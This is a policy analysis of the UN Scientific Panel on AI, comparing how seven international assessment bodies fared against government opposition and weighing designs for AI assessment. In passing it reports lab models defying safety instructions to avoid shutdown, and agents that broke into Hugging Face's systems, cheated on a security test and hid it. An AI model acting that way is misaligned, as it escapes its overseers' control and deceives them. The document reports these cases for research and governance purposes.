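The UN panel's main conclusion about advanced AI is that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, models have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and no scientific method can guarantee that an agent will obey. The members write that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but they do not estimate how likely such outcomes are.

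Much of the report is about power and access. In 2025 companies produced 91 percent of notable AI models. Institutions in the United States produced 59 of these models, those in China 35 and those elsewhere 13. The members argue that a country can use foreign models and still have no say over their standards and safeguards. According to Bengio, governments also asked most about this when the co-chairs met the Assembly on 19 June.

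#### Agreement among forty authors

The panel's mandate is to record both consensus and disagreement, but the preliminary report contains little disagreement. A notice at the front describes the text as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. The report prints no dissents, whereas the International AI Safety Report at least lets a government's adviser put an objection on the record.

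Ressa told journalists that the text was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called it the minimum that all the members agreed on. Her description is hard to reconcile with a notice that members need not endorse all of the text. It also doesn't show readers which warnings a few members wanted to strengthen and which others wanted to remove.

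The panel's members cite conflicting evidence on jobs. In American data, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 percent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. The members suggest that different national institutions explain the gap. At the launch, Bengio also said that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, while others expect exponential progress to continue.

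#### No recommendations

Journalists repeatedly asked the co-chairs why the panel made no recommendations, for instance on whether an international body should examine new models before release. Bengio answered that facts and preferences are different, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He mentioned the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. People who had seen that process had advised the panel to leave policy to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the forum for governments that the Assembly created in the same resolution as the panel.

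A reporter from Agence France-Presse objected that climate scientists had spent decades describing a problem without getting governments to act. Bengio replied that the panel's members can still argue for policies elsewhere, as he and Ressa do.

The report draws this line less clearly than Bengio suggests. The members write that national and regional AI safety institutes "may help" countries build expertise, and that a Global Fund on AI proposed by Guterres may help pay for development. Both statements are mild, but a government that distrusts the UN could read the second as support for the Secretary-General's plans.

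### How governments and scientists received it

The panel released the report five days before the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, where the panel was due to present its findings to governments. More than 30 of the 40 members were expected to attend, according to a press release by the UN Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The June drafts had provided for a presentation at the dialogue, with no vote on the report or approval of its wording.

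The United States does not appear to have answered the report in public, but its conduct that summer gives some indication of why it objected. In June the US Department of Commerce used export controls to make the American company Anthropic disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 18 days. This shows the government was willing to restrict advanced AI when it saw a reason. Concern for sovereignty, meaning that Washington rather than the UN should decide, therefore explains its opposition to the panel better than a general wish to leave innovation alone.

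Chinese reactions were friendly. The state news agency, Xinhua, reported the findings and the co-chairs' warnings without criticism. The commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised the report as a balanced starting point and welcomed its attention to developing countries. It also expressed pride in the two Chinese members and in the report's mention of Chinese models that anyone can download, such as Qwen and DeepSeek. China had asked for an emphasis on capacity-building and largely got one, so it had little reason to object.

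Independent researchers were more critical. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that readers cannot check whether the panel is biased, though they do not accuse it of bias. The panel had not published its method for choosing topics or settling disagreements, or its members' declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations.

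Tucker and colleagues also point out that the panel criticises companies for assessing their own systems and then uses evidence from those companies without explaining how it corrects for the problem. For example, flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a blog post by a commentator who had criticised the same evidence months earlier, states that the report's account of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model rests on two documents from Anthropic and one from a partner in its testing programme. If outsiders could not test the model, the panel had few alternatives, but it could have said so beside the claim.

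Tucker and colleagues also think that the panel's report gives too much space to the most powerful systems and catastrophic risks compared with the harm that existing systems already do, and that this reflects the research interests of some prominent members. This criticism is weaker than the one about method, because the report covers seven fields, from education to child safety, and deals at length with deepfakes, discrimination and inequality. But without a published method, nobody can show that the panel chose its priorities for good reasons.

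Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism came from people who did not want it to fail. Opponents could still use the same points, which overlap with what the United States had said about transparency.

### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

The resolution lets the panel issue short thematic briefs between its annual reports. Oweke notes that the briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny. The panel published its first brief on 21 September 2026, as heads of government gathered in New York. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

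Researchers have long thought that a loss of control would require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents cheated on a security test and tried to hide it.

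The panel found that stopping this incident did not show that people could reliably control more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as reassurance. At an event the same day, Barral and Ressa warned against apocalyptic language about AI, and Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*.

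The brief shows that the panel can respond within months to an event that an annual report would have covered too late. The panel also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure in one company could spread across borders. This is awkward for the United States, since Lovelace had told the UN to return to "core missions", the first of which was peace and security.

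### Money, rules and the report due in 2027

Funding is the least settled part of the arrangement. Under the June drafts, the Secretary-General was to support the panel within existing resources, but many members were not paying their UN dues in full, which makes voluntary donors important. The panel names four: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology wealth. By July, the panel had not said how much each gave or on what conditions.

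The issue became more damaging in September, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties give companies and governments an easy reason to dismiss a report they dislike. They do not prove that donors influenced the findings, and the panel's brief four days earlier had criticized OpenAI.

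Tucker and colleagues report that the panel's secretariat sits within the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy mandate and helped to review the candidates. Many governments did not want the secretariat there. The panel's scientists may be entirely free to write what they think, but outsiders cannot easily see where the office's administrative help stops.

Guterres has made the separation of science from policy harder to defend. When he launched the preliminary report, he urged governments not to wait and said "shared rules" were needed. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked them to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He was entitled to ask for this, and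 the panel had not recommended it. But he had chosen the panel's members, and American officials who had predicted that a UN assessment would lead to UN rules could cite his speech as evidence.

By December 2026 there was no public sign that the United States had changed its position. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and the second Global Dialogue is scheduled for that May in New York. The members need to settle their working rules before then if they are to answer the British request and the criticism from scientists.

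The June drafts also provided for the Assembly to review the panel during the session that opens in September 2027. The United States could call another vote then, but it would have to win over a great many governments to close the panel. It could do more harm by discouraging American companies from sharing evidence.

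## Why some proposals were blocked and others were not

Two of the seven proposals failed. Governments never agreed to a study of solar geoengineering, and the AI panel that Canada and France wanted became a partnership with no duty to assess the science. The other five went ahead, although at least one government objected to each.

| Case | Proposer | Main objectors | Stated grounds | Stage of the objection | Decision rule | Result |
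|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, since 1988 | UNEP and the WMO | Large developing countries (2014); Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and others (since 2024) | Unfair grouping of countries; too little time to take part | Summaries and timetable | Consensus | Still at work, with no agreed dates for its next reports |
| Solar geoengineering, 2019 and 2024 | Switzerland | United States and Saudi Arabia; in 2024 also the African group | Wrong forum, duplication, too early; in 2024 also fear of making the technology respectable | Draft mandate | Consensus by habit, though the rules allow a vote | Withdrawn twice |
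| Agriculture, 2004–2008 | World Bank and FAO | Australia, Canada, United States; two companies | Lack of balance on biotechnology and trade | Drafts and final summaries | Line-by-line approval, with dissent recorded in an annex | Published once |
| Nuclear war, 2024 | Ireland and New Zealand | France, Russia, United Kingdom | Effects already known; no help to disarmament | Creation | Majority vote | Created by 136 votes to 3 |
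| Canadian and French AI panel, 2018–2020 | Canada and France | United States | Too much regulation; duplication of the OECD | Before the launch | Agreement of all G7 members | Became GPAI |
| International AI Safety Report, since 2023 | United Kingdom | Ireland (2024); United States (2026) | Tone and scope; the United States gave no reason | Final drafts | The Chair decides | Published |
| UN scientific panel on AI, 2025 | A UN advisory body | United States | Overreach, sovereignty, opaque selection | Appointment of members | No vote on creation; majority vote on members | Members appointed by 117 votes to 2 |

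### Consensus and the threat of a vote

In five cases, the outcome fits the decision rule fairly well, with proposals failing where one state could stop them and succeeding where none could. The solar geoengineering study and the Canadian and French panel both needed general agreement and did not get it. The panel on nuclear war needed only a majority, and it went ahead. In the agriculture assessment and the AI Safety Report, a government could put its objection in print but could not stop publication.

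The IPCC fits this explanation only in part. It has worked by consensus since 1988 and survived, although the consensus rule lets a few governments delay its timetable. The UN panel on AI also fits imperfectly, because the General Assembly created it without a vote and the United States did not block it. But the United States could not have stopped the panel by asking for a vote, since the panel's supporters, who had 117 votes six months later, would very probably have won.

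Although the UN Environment Assembly's rules also allow votes, Switzerland failed there because it could not credibly threaten to call one. It ended with one co-sponsor in 2024, whereas the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that Ireland and New Zealand had 30 for the panel on nuclear war.

By a rough count, Switzerland would have found it hard to win a vote in 2024. The African group has 54 members. Five other governments that Biermann and Gupta list as supporting the group, plus the United States, Saudi Arabia and Japan, bring the likely opponents of the Swiss expert group to 62. Switzerland, Monaco, Norway and the 27 members of the European Union make 30 states that wanted some kind of assessment. If all 193 members had voted, Switzerland would have needed 97 votes, including 67 of the remaining 101. The count assumes that every African government would have voted with its group,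 which is uncertain, but Switzerland had little reason to call a vote.

Research on international organisations supports the idea that voting rules matter. Disagreement among members hinders decisions more when they require unanimity than when a majority is enough, while a large membership is a greater hindrance under majority voting. The General Assembly nevertheless created the panel on nuclear war despite having 193 members.

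Decision-making rules are also partly a result of the politics they are supposed to explain. In *What Consensus?*, Gould (2016) coded the decision-making rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus. States that expect to lose votes have reason to ask for consensus, however powerful they are. Saudi Arabia did something similar when it argued that the IPCC's timetable was a matter of substance, on which members may not vote. The World Trade Organization may decide by simple majority, with one vote for each member, but it rarely does. A proposal's sponsor can therefore find that members refuse to use a majority rule even where one exists.

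### Powerful states often lost

The power of the objecting states does not explain which proposals were blocked. The United States opposed or withheld support from five of the seven bodies. It got most of what it wanted on solar geoengineering and on the Canadian and French panel, but could not stop the agriculture assessment, the AI Safety Report or the UN panel on AI. France, Russia and Britain, three permanent members of the Security Council, lost heavily on nuclear war. A long decline in American influence does not explain the pattern either, since the United States lost in 2008 and succeeded in 2024.

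The number of objecting governments explains the outcomes no better. One government was enough to change the Canadian and French panel, while three could not stop the panel on nuclear war. The number of objectors matters a great deal in a vote and hardly at all under consensus, so it explains little unless the decision rule is also considered.

A powerful state's objection seems to have mattered most when the sponsors thought they needed that state. Canada and France redesigned their panel because they wanted the United States to join. Ireland and New Zealand needed nothing from the nuclear-armed states to start work. The AI Safety Report, the UN panel on AI and the IPCC have so far had enough staff or money from other sources to continue without American support.

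This explanation may also apply to Switzerland's failure, because UNEP depends on donors, although no negotiator is on record as saying that fear of losing funds decided the outcome. The explanation fits most of the cases, but it was drawn from them, so only new cases could test it properly.

### Opposition from one side or from two

The 2024 proposal on solar geoengineering is the only clear case in which governments opposed a study for opposite reasons, and it failed. Proposals can also fail without opposition from both sides. American resistance was enough to change the Canadian and French panel, and the opposition to Switzerland's 2019 proposal came mainly from one side.

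In 2024 the two sides disagreed more about non-use than about precaution. The United States said it "was fine" with mentioning a precautionary approach, according to the Third World Network, but it and Saudi Arabia opposed any reference to non-use agreements or moratoriums. African governments insisted on a reference to their call for non-use, so agreement on precaution was not enough for a deal.

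The agriculture assessment was finished even though companies and campaigners distrusted it from opposite sides. Neither group had a vote in the governments' plenary, and most of them at first saw some advantage in taking part. In the negotiations over the UN panel on AI, developing countries and richer ones disagreed about how much influence governments should have, but both preferred a panel to none, unlike the United States and the African group in Nairobi.

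### Breadth and the power to recommend

Broad proposals did not fail more often than narrow ones, even though a narrow mandate gives governments fewer things to dispute. The IPCC, the agriculture assessment and the UN panel on AI were all set up with very broad subjects. Switzerland narrowed its proposal between 2019 and 2024 by leaving out carbon removal, and almost immediately lost two of its three co-sponsors.

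One difficulty is that a mandate can be broad on some topics and narrow on others. In 2024 the American position on solar geoengineering was broader than the African one on benefits but narrower on law, ethics and security, so Switzerland could not satisfy both by broadening or narrowing the whole mandate.

The power to recommend policy separates the blocked proposals from the others a little better. Canada and France gave their panel a role in guiding policy, and the United States objected to that role. The panel on nuclear war is not required to make recommendations, and the UN panel on AI is not allowed to prescribe policy. But Switzerland's 2019 draft failed even though it took no position on whether to research geoengineering. The United States also accused the UN of trying to regulate AI, although the panel has no power to do so. Giving up the power to recommend policy may reassure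 undecided governments, but it has not satisfied determined opponents.

### Rival forums

Objectors to both failed proposals pointed to a rival forum. For solar geoengineering they named the IPCC and later the World Climate Research Programme, and for AI they named the OECD. The dispute over the agriculture assessment involved no comparable alternative. Britain said that enough research on nuclear war already existed, but it did not suggest another institution to bring it together.

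The UN panel on AI does not fit this pattern, because it had more competitors than any other body in the table. The OECD's work on AI and the International AI Safety Report were already under way. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes two initiatives that have appeared since. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI and economic growth at a summit in Washington. Scientific assessment is not the main purpose of either initiative, but both compete with the UN for ministers' attention.

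A likely reason for the difference is who could join the rival forum. The IPCC admits almost every state, and all the G7 countries belong to the OECD, so the argument about duplication was at least plausible to the governments whose support Switzerland, Canada and France needed. It was much less convincing to the many countries that had no part in earlier efforts to govern AI, because the UN panel duplicated nothing they were part of.

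### Whether a vote produces a body worth blocking

A serious objection to the idea that majority voting protects assessment bodies is that governments may accept losing a vote because they expect to ignore the result. After the vote on the nuclear panel, a British Foreign Office spokesperson said, "We don't need an independent scientific panel to tell us that", according to BritCham Singapore's *UK says it voted against UN nuclear war panel*.

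Governments fight over the IPCC's publication dates because they use its reports in climate negotiations. States may accept majority rule only for bodies whose assessments don't matter to them, and insist on consensus for the rest. If so, sponsors who seek a vote will succeed only in creating bodies that no state needed to block.

The dispute over solar geoengineering counts against the stronger version of this argument. Biermann and Gupta describe UNEP as having "little power", and the last Swiss drafts asked very little of it, but the United States still objected. In an organisation that works by consensus, a government can very easily stop even a minor study, so its objection is weak evidence of how much the study would have mattered.

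Opponents also put more effort into the votes they lost than indifferent governments would have. Britain and France reportedly lobbied their allies. According to the United Nations, the United States requested a recorded vote on the appointments to the UN panel on AI, a step that Mexico and others publicly regretted. These efforts may have been meant partly for domestic audiences, but a state that considered the panel irrelevant could have let the appointments pass without objecting.

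American conduct since then has been somewhere between obstruction and indifference. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 the United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to speak at the first session of the Global Dialogue, which it had denounced in February. She talked about adopting AI and about economic growth.

The objection is therefore right about a body's influence but only partly right about its creation. A majority can create a body over the resistance of governments that care about the outcome, but it can't make those governments use the body's findings. Consensus doesn't guarantee that governments will use the findings either, as four governments showed when they refused to welcome the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming.

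### Survival, independence and influence

Success for an assessment body can mean survival, scientific independence or influence, and much of the confusion about it comes from treating these as one outcome. A body survives if it is set up and completes its task or, if it is permanent, continues working. It is scientifically independent if governments, companies and donors cannot change its experts' conclusions. It has influence if governments act differently because of it, or at least have to deal with its findings when they negotiate. The ratings below are judgements based on the public record up to December 2026.

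| Case | Survival | Scientific independence | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | High | Medium: authors control the chapters, governments approve the summaries | High |
| Solar geoengineering | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Agriculture | Medium: one report, no successor | Medium: no government veto, but heavy lobbying of authors | Low |
| Nuclear war | High so far; report due in 2027 | High so far | Too early to rate |
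| Canadian and French AI panel | Low: continued as GPAI without regular assessments | Medium at first, low since the 2024 merger | Low |
| International AI Safety Report | Medium: no permanent host | High towards governments in general, less clear towards the British host | Medium, on thin evidence |
| UN panel on AI | High for now; members' terms end in February 2029 | Medium: no government approval, but undisclosed interests and methods | Too early to rate |

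No body scores high on all three. The IPCC comes closest, and it also gives governments the most say over its summaries. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The science of AI is too important to be left to the scientists* quotes a line calling scientific independence "often a recipe for political irrelevance". The IPCC's case seems to support this, as does governments' neglect of the independent Global Biodiversity Assessment.

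Other evidence casts doubt on the idea that governments pay more attention to reports they control. The scientists who met at Villach in 1985 did not represent governments, yet their warning changed the politics of climate change. GPAI's members gained control over its reports in 2024, but there is no sign that they have paid more attention to the reports since. The IPCC has also had almost forty years to build a reputation, while the three youngest bodies have had three years at most. Its influence may be due as much to its age, and to a treaty process in which governments request its reports, as to line-by-line approval.

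In a more careful version of the argument, Oweke says that institutions lose authority when they fail to balance government involvement against scientists' freedom. The right balance is hard to identify in advance, and the IPCC's current deadlock suggests that it can shift even in an old institution.

The comparative research collected by Mitchell in *Global environmental assessments* attributes influence to the same three standards of relevance, credibility and legitimacy. The agriculture assessment gave seats to almost everyone with an interest in farming, but the companies and several prominent experts still did not find it credible enough. Haas (2017), in *The Epistemic Authority of Solution-Oriented Global Environmental Assessments*, emphasizes legitimacy when an assessment deals with solutions. This fits the IPCC's 2014 summary on mitigation, where governments fought hardest over text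 bearing on who should act.

This research is less helpful for explaining which proposals survive, because it mostly compares assessments that were carried out. A government can block a proposal even if the science would have been credible and the subject is highly relevant. Relevance may itself provoke opposition, since nobody has much reason to block a study that would not affect any decision.

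#### Early evidence on the UN panel's influence

The UN sent the first report of its AI panel to all 193 member states, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), and more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the Dialogue a few days later.

Governments' statements there were only loosely related to the panel's main warning, which was about the control of autonomous systems. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that, of the themes that recurred in participants' statements, only access to the technology was one on which governments might make commitments. Participants said very little about where governments could deal with AI as a threat to peace and security. In consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

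Some participants in a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues were more positive. They thought the panel's report had extended the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to safety and security, and that it and the International AI Safety Report had helped different forums converge on a shared list of risks. The participants are anonymous, and many people at such a meeting work on international AI policy and may overestimate what reports achieve. Participants also noted that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, so the panel could outlast the forum it writes for.

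The panel may be less independent than its formal rules suggest. Tucker and colleagues point out that it must publish in time for the Dialogue, on a political calendar it does not control. Governments cannot veto its findings, but its own members can come close to doing so if the panel includes only findings with broad support. This can also make its reports less direct, which independence was meant to prevent.

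### Limits of the comparison

Seven cases are too few to separate five explanations, especially when several apply to the same case. The 2024 solar geoengineering proposal faced a forum that usually decided by consensus, a powerful objector, opposition from two sides and a rival forum, so nobody can tell which of these would have been enough to block it alone. The cases are also connected. The sponsors of later bodies had watched the IPCC, Bengio chairs the AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the United States was involved in almost every case.

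A larger problem is that the selection includes only disputes that somebody wrote about. UNEP's *Proposed clustering for draft resolutions and decisions* shows how easily other failures go unnoticed. At the 2024 session, Sri Lanka withdrew one draft a week before the opening, and the committee of the whole did not endorse another Sri Lankan draft, on climate justice. Both received far less attention than the Swiss text. Private pressure on a sponsor before a draft exists is even harder to trace. The selection also omits studies that no government opposed, so the seven cases cannot show how often states object.

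The evidence is weakest on motives. Governments usually give respectable reasons for objecting, and much of what is known about their other reasons comes from campaigners, rival negotiators or unnamed officials. Who objected, when, and under which rule is much better documented. Findings based on those records, such as the importance of a believable threat to call a vote, are therefore more reliable than findings about what the United States or Saudi Arabia feared.

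## Designing an assessment body for advanced AI that can survive opposition

Hostile governments have not been able to close either of the two existing AI bodies, the International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel. But neither body can force anyone to give it evidence, so a government or company that wants to weaken an assessment of advanced AI can probably do more harm by withholding information than by voting against it.

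### Why AI is harder to assess

Companies hold much of the newest evidence on advanced AI, whereas universities and public agencies collect most of the measurements that climate scientists use. Pouget and colleagues note that competition and legal worries could influence what companies choose to share. To have an impact sooner, researchers also publish a lot of important AI work without peer review, so assessors have to judge its quality themselves.

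Some of the evidence concerns models the public has never used. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors that use.

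A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, as the UN panel cited, it grows to between three and eight times the published figure within a year. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) describes what the panel called an "evidence dilemma", in which governments want reliable data before they legislate, but the technology has often changed by the time the data exist.

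The methods for assessing AI risk are also immature. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the probability of each. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this approach does not work for general-purpose systems in open-ended settings, and that experts have not agreed on the best way to model AI risks. This makes it easier for a hostile government to dismiss a panel's warning as opinion.

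Finally, the United States and China dominate advanced AI. China has roughly 15 percent of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers, according to The Next Web, and the United States has most of the rest. Most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in one of the two countries. Each government can pressure its own companies, so two governments could keep most of the private evidence from an international body.

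### A commission, or two separate reports

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, in which experts would establish what they agree on about the opportunities and risks. The paper's authors included Bengio and employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. There was little research on the risks of advanced AI, whereas a recent IPCC assessment, they noted, had drawn on 14,000 papers. They therefore suggested that the commission also organise conferences, publish research agendas and give researchers a common set of terms.

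They wanted a clear buffer between the experts and officials acting for their states. Yet they also suggested having governments approve the text line by line if legitimacy was the main concern, which would remove much of that buffer. They doubted that a commission with broad political representation could build scientific consensus, and thought that less formal advisory panels might respond faster. The International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned later that year, is closer to those panels than to the commission. The UN panel has the wide geographic membership they recommended and, as they also suggested, is not allowed to prescribe policy.

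Pouget and colleagues argued a year later that no single body could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government, so they proposed two. Scientists and officials would write a broad report together under the UN over several years, much as the IPCC does, and negotiating it would help to win governments over. Independent academics would write a narrow report on advanced AI at least once a year, and governments would do little more than endorse its questions. The two bodies could share advisers and sign a formal agreement, but the narrow report would not have to wait for the UN.

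Two international bodies now assess advanced AI. One of them, the UN panel, works more like the UN committee on atomic radiation, whose reports do not need governments' approval, than like the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues considered the committee a less suitable model for AI because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. They feared that a scientist-led UN report would dilute the material on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that governments' involvement brings. The panel's first report warned about the control of autonomous systems, so it did not dilute the risks much. Their concern about legitimacy is more plausible, because governments at the Global Dialogue said little about that warning.

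### A council of states, or a scientific conference

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to combine independent experts with a formal role for governments. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to government or industry would write the yearly report, drawing on four working groups. The council would approve the experts and the report, by a two-thirds majority if necessary. Any member could record dissent in a footnote, but changing the text would also require a two-thirds majority.

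If all 40 states voted, an amendment would need 27 votes, so no single government could remove a sentence. But 14 states could block approval of the whole report.

The proposal draws on research by Lall, who co-wrote it, into why some international organisations work better than others. His *Beyond Institutional Design* studied 53 organisations, using evaluations by five governments and a survey of staff. It argues that organisations perform badly mainly because states use them for narrow national ends, and that those with more freedom from states do better. For example, it compares the World Food Programme with the FAO. Both had nearly universal membership, about 4,000 staff and a mandate for food security, but British and Australian evaluators rated the World Food Programme among the best organisations and the FAO among the worst.

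Lall also argues that this freedom, which formal rules cannot guarantee, comes from lasting alliances with other organisations above and below the level of the state, and from work too technical for governments to control easily. His study covers organisations that deliver aid and services as well as those that produce knowledge, so his findings may not apply fully to a scientific panel. AI is technical, but companies hold much of the expertise, so its complexity could make a panel depend on them instead of on governments.

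The proposal would let a large majority of states rewrite the experts' text, which is odd given this research. Morse and colleagues defend this power by arguing that governments are more likely to use a report they have influenced. The General Assembly created no such council, but it did adopt some features that the proposal shared with the UN's own drafts, including a list of experts chosen by the Secretary-General and a yearly report timed for the Global Dialogue. It also allowed short reports between the yearly ones, as Morse and colleagues had wanted. It replaced the ban on industry ties with a duty to disclose them.

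In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes a process without governments, organised by NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He distinguishes between summarising evidence, which he thinks the International AI Safety Report does well, and getting scientists to agree on what it means, which he thought no institution was doing. NeurIPS would take on this second task by holding extended debates and reporting the remaining disagreements honestly.

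No state could veto the result, but companies might influence it. NeurIPS depends heavily on AI industry funding, and people from the industry help lead it. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else, but the conference would still have its sponsors. None of the bodies that governments have created works this way.

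### Design choices and their costs

If only willing states found the body, a reluctant government cannot obtain a weaker mandate in exchange for joining, as the United States did with the Canadian and French panel. The drawback is a narrower membership. Ho and colleagues, discussing a separate body to set AI standards, warn that like-minded countries reach decisions more easily but may struggle to enlist others later. Pouget and colleagues think a good host must have, at a minimum, the countries most involved in developing advanced AI as members. Founders could reduce the problem by letting latecomers join at any time, but only on the original terms.

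Majority voting prevents one state from blocking a budget, a timetable or a list of members. But it doesn't oblige outvoted states to help, and a state that has lost a vote in public may become more hostile. A two-thirds rule is a reasonable compromise for rare decisions, such as changing the mandate, but it gives a minority too much power to delay routine ones.

An independent appointment committee, which the UN negotiators dropped, would make it harder for governments or the Secretary-General to pick experts whose conclusions they can predict. But strict rules against outside ties exclude people who know the newest systems, so Morse and colleagues would admit up to three experts with industry or civil society ties to each working group of 15 to 20. Offering governments more candidates than seats would answer an American complaint about the UN panel, but it would also let them reject experts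 they dislike.

Giving experts editorial control probably protects an assessment most, because governments cannot then delete findings they dislike. The drawback, as with the International AI Safety Report, is weaker commitment from governments. A small editorial board with rotating members would work more slowly than a single chair, but critics would have less reason to treat its conclusions as one person's views.

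Letting objectors publish their dissent in footnotes gives them an alternative to a veto. Morse and colleagues also want the main text to include every credible position, which would show readers where scientists disagree. Governments can use footnotes to make a minor doubt look like a serious dispute, so the report's authors should be able to reply beside each objection. Under Morse and colleagues' proposal, councils representing industry and civil society could add footnotes only if all their members agreed. This would limit the number of footnotes but prevent minorities within each council from recording their dissent.

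A narrow scope saves time and reduces argument, but a report can then lose the support of countries that worry more about missing the benefits of AI. Pouget and colleagues include China and France among these countries, so a report only on extreme risks could lose the support of an important country that develops AI.

A body with several funders can survive losing any one of them, but more donors also mean more interests to disclose and more work for a small secretariat. The UN panel's donors have already given critics grounds to question its independence. Two sensible tests of a body's funding are whether it could finish its current report if its largest donor left, and whether it publishes each donor's conditions.

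If there is more than one assessment body, an objector has to obstruct several. A finding is also harder to dismiss when two bodies reach it through separate work. Bommasani disagrees with Pouget and colleagues here, because he thinks parallel efforts can fragment scientific consensus. Bengio is also involved in both AI bodies, and both rely on evidence from the same companies, so one personal attack on him or one refusal to share data could hurt both.

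### If the main host state rejects the body

Suppose the United States goes beyond voting against the UN panel and also refuses to fund it, tells its agencies not to cooperate, and persuades American companies to give the experts only what they already publish. The panel could still meet and report, since it needs neither American consent nor American public money, but some parts of its work would suffer more than others.

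| Task | Effect of American rejection |
|---|---|
| Reviewing published research | Continues |
| Assessing effects on jobs, education and crime outside the United States | Continues |
| Using tests of models that anyone can download, including Chinese ones | Continues |
| Using foreign researchers' tests of American models on sale | Continues while they have access |
| Assessing unreleased American models | Stops, apart from what companies and evaluators publish |
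| Checking companies' claims about their safeguards | Largely stops |
| Explaining incidents inside American companies | Depends on published investigations |

The panel's work would suffer most on the question of whether developers can control their newest systems, which is the subject of its most serious warning. Even research on released models could be interrupted, because the US government can cut off foreign researchers at short notice, as its export controls on Anthropic's models showed.

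Other governments could replace some of the missing evidence by requiring information from companies that sell in their markets. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks signatories to model serious risks using "state of the art" methods. But it doesn't define those methods, as Jackson and colleagues point out, so an assessment body might struggle to compare the results.

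The panel could also publish a list of the evidence it requested and who refused to provide it. Readers would then know what was missing and which companies had withheld it, although the panel would still lack the evidence. However, companies that now share a little evidence informally might stop.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The United States opposes a UN assessment but not all outside scrutiny. In late September 2026, President Trump presented the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still largely control what outsiders see and what reaches the public.

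Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish all its safety information because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. It therefore gives evaluators access and has them publish reasoned conclusions. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving this access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

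The table compares the terms of access for METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI. These terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
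|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Code, data, training results and unfinished models, for agreed questions, models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that is technically infeasible to provide, a security risk or intellectual property |
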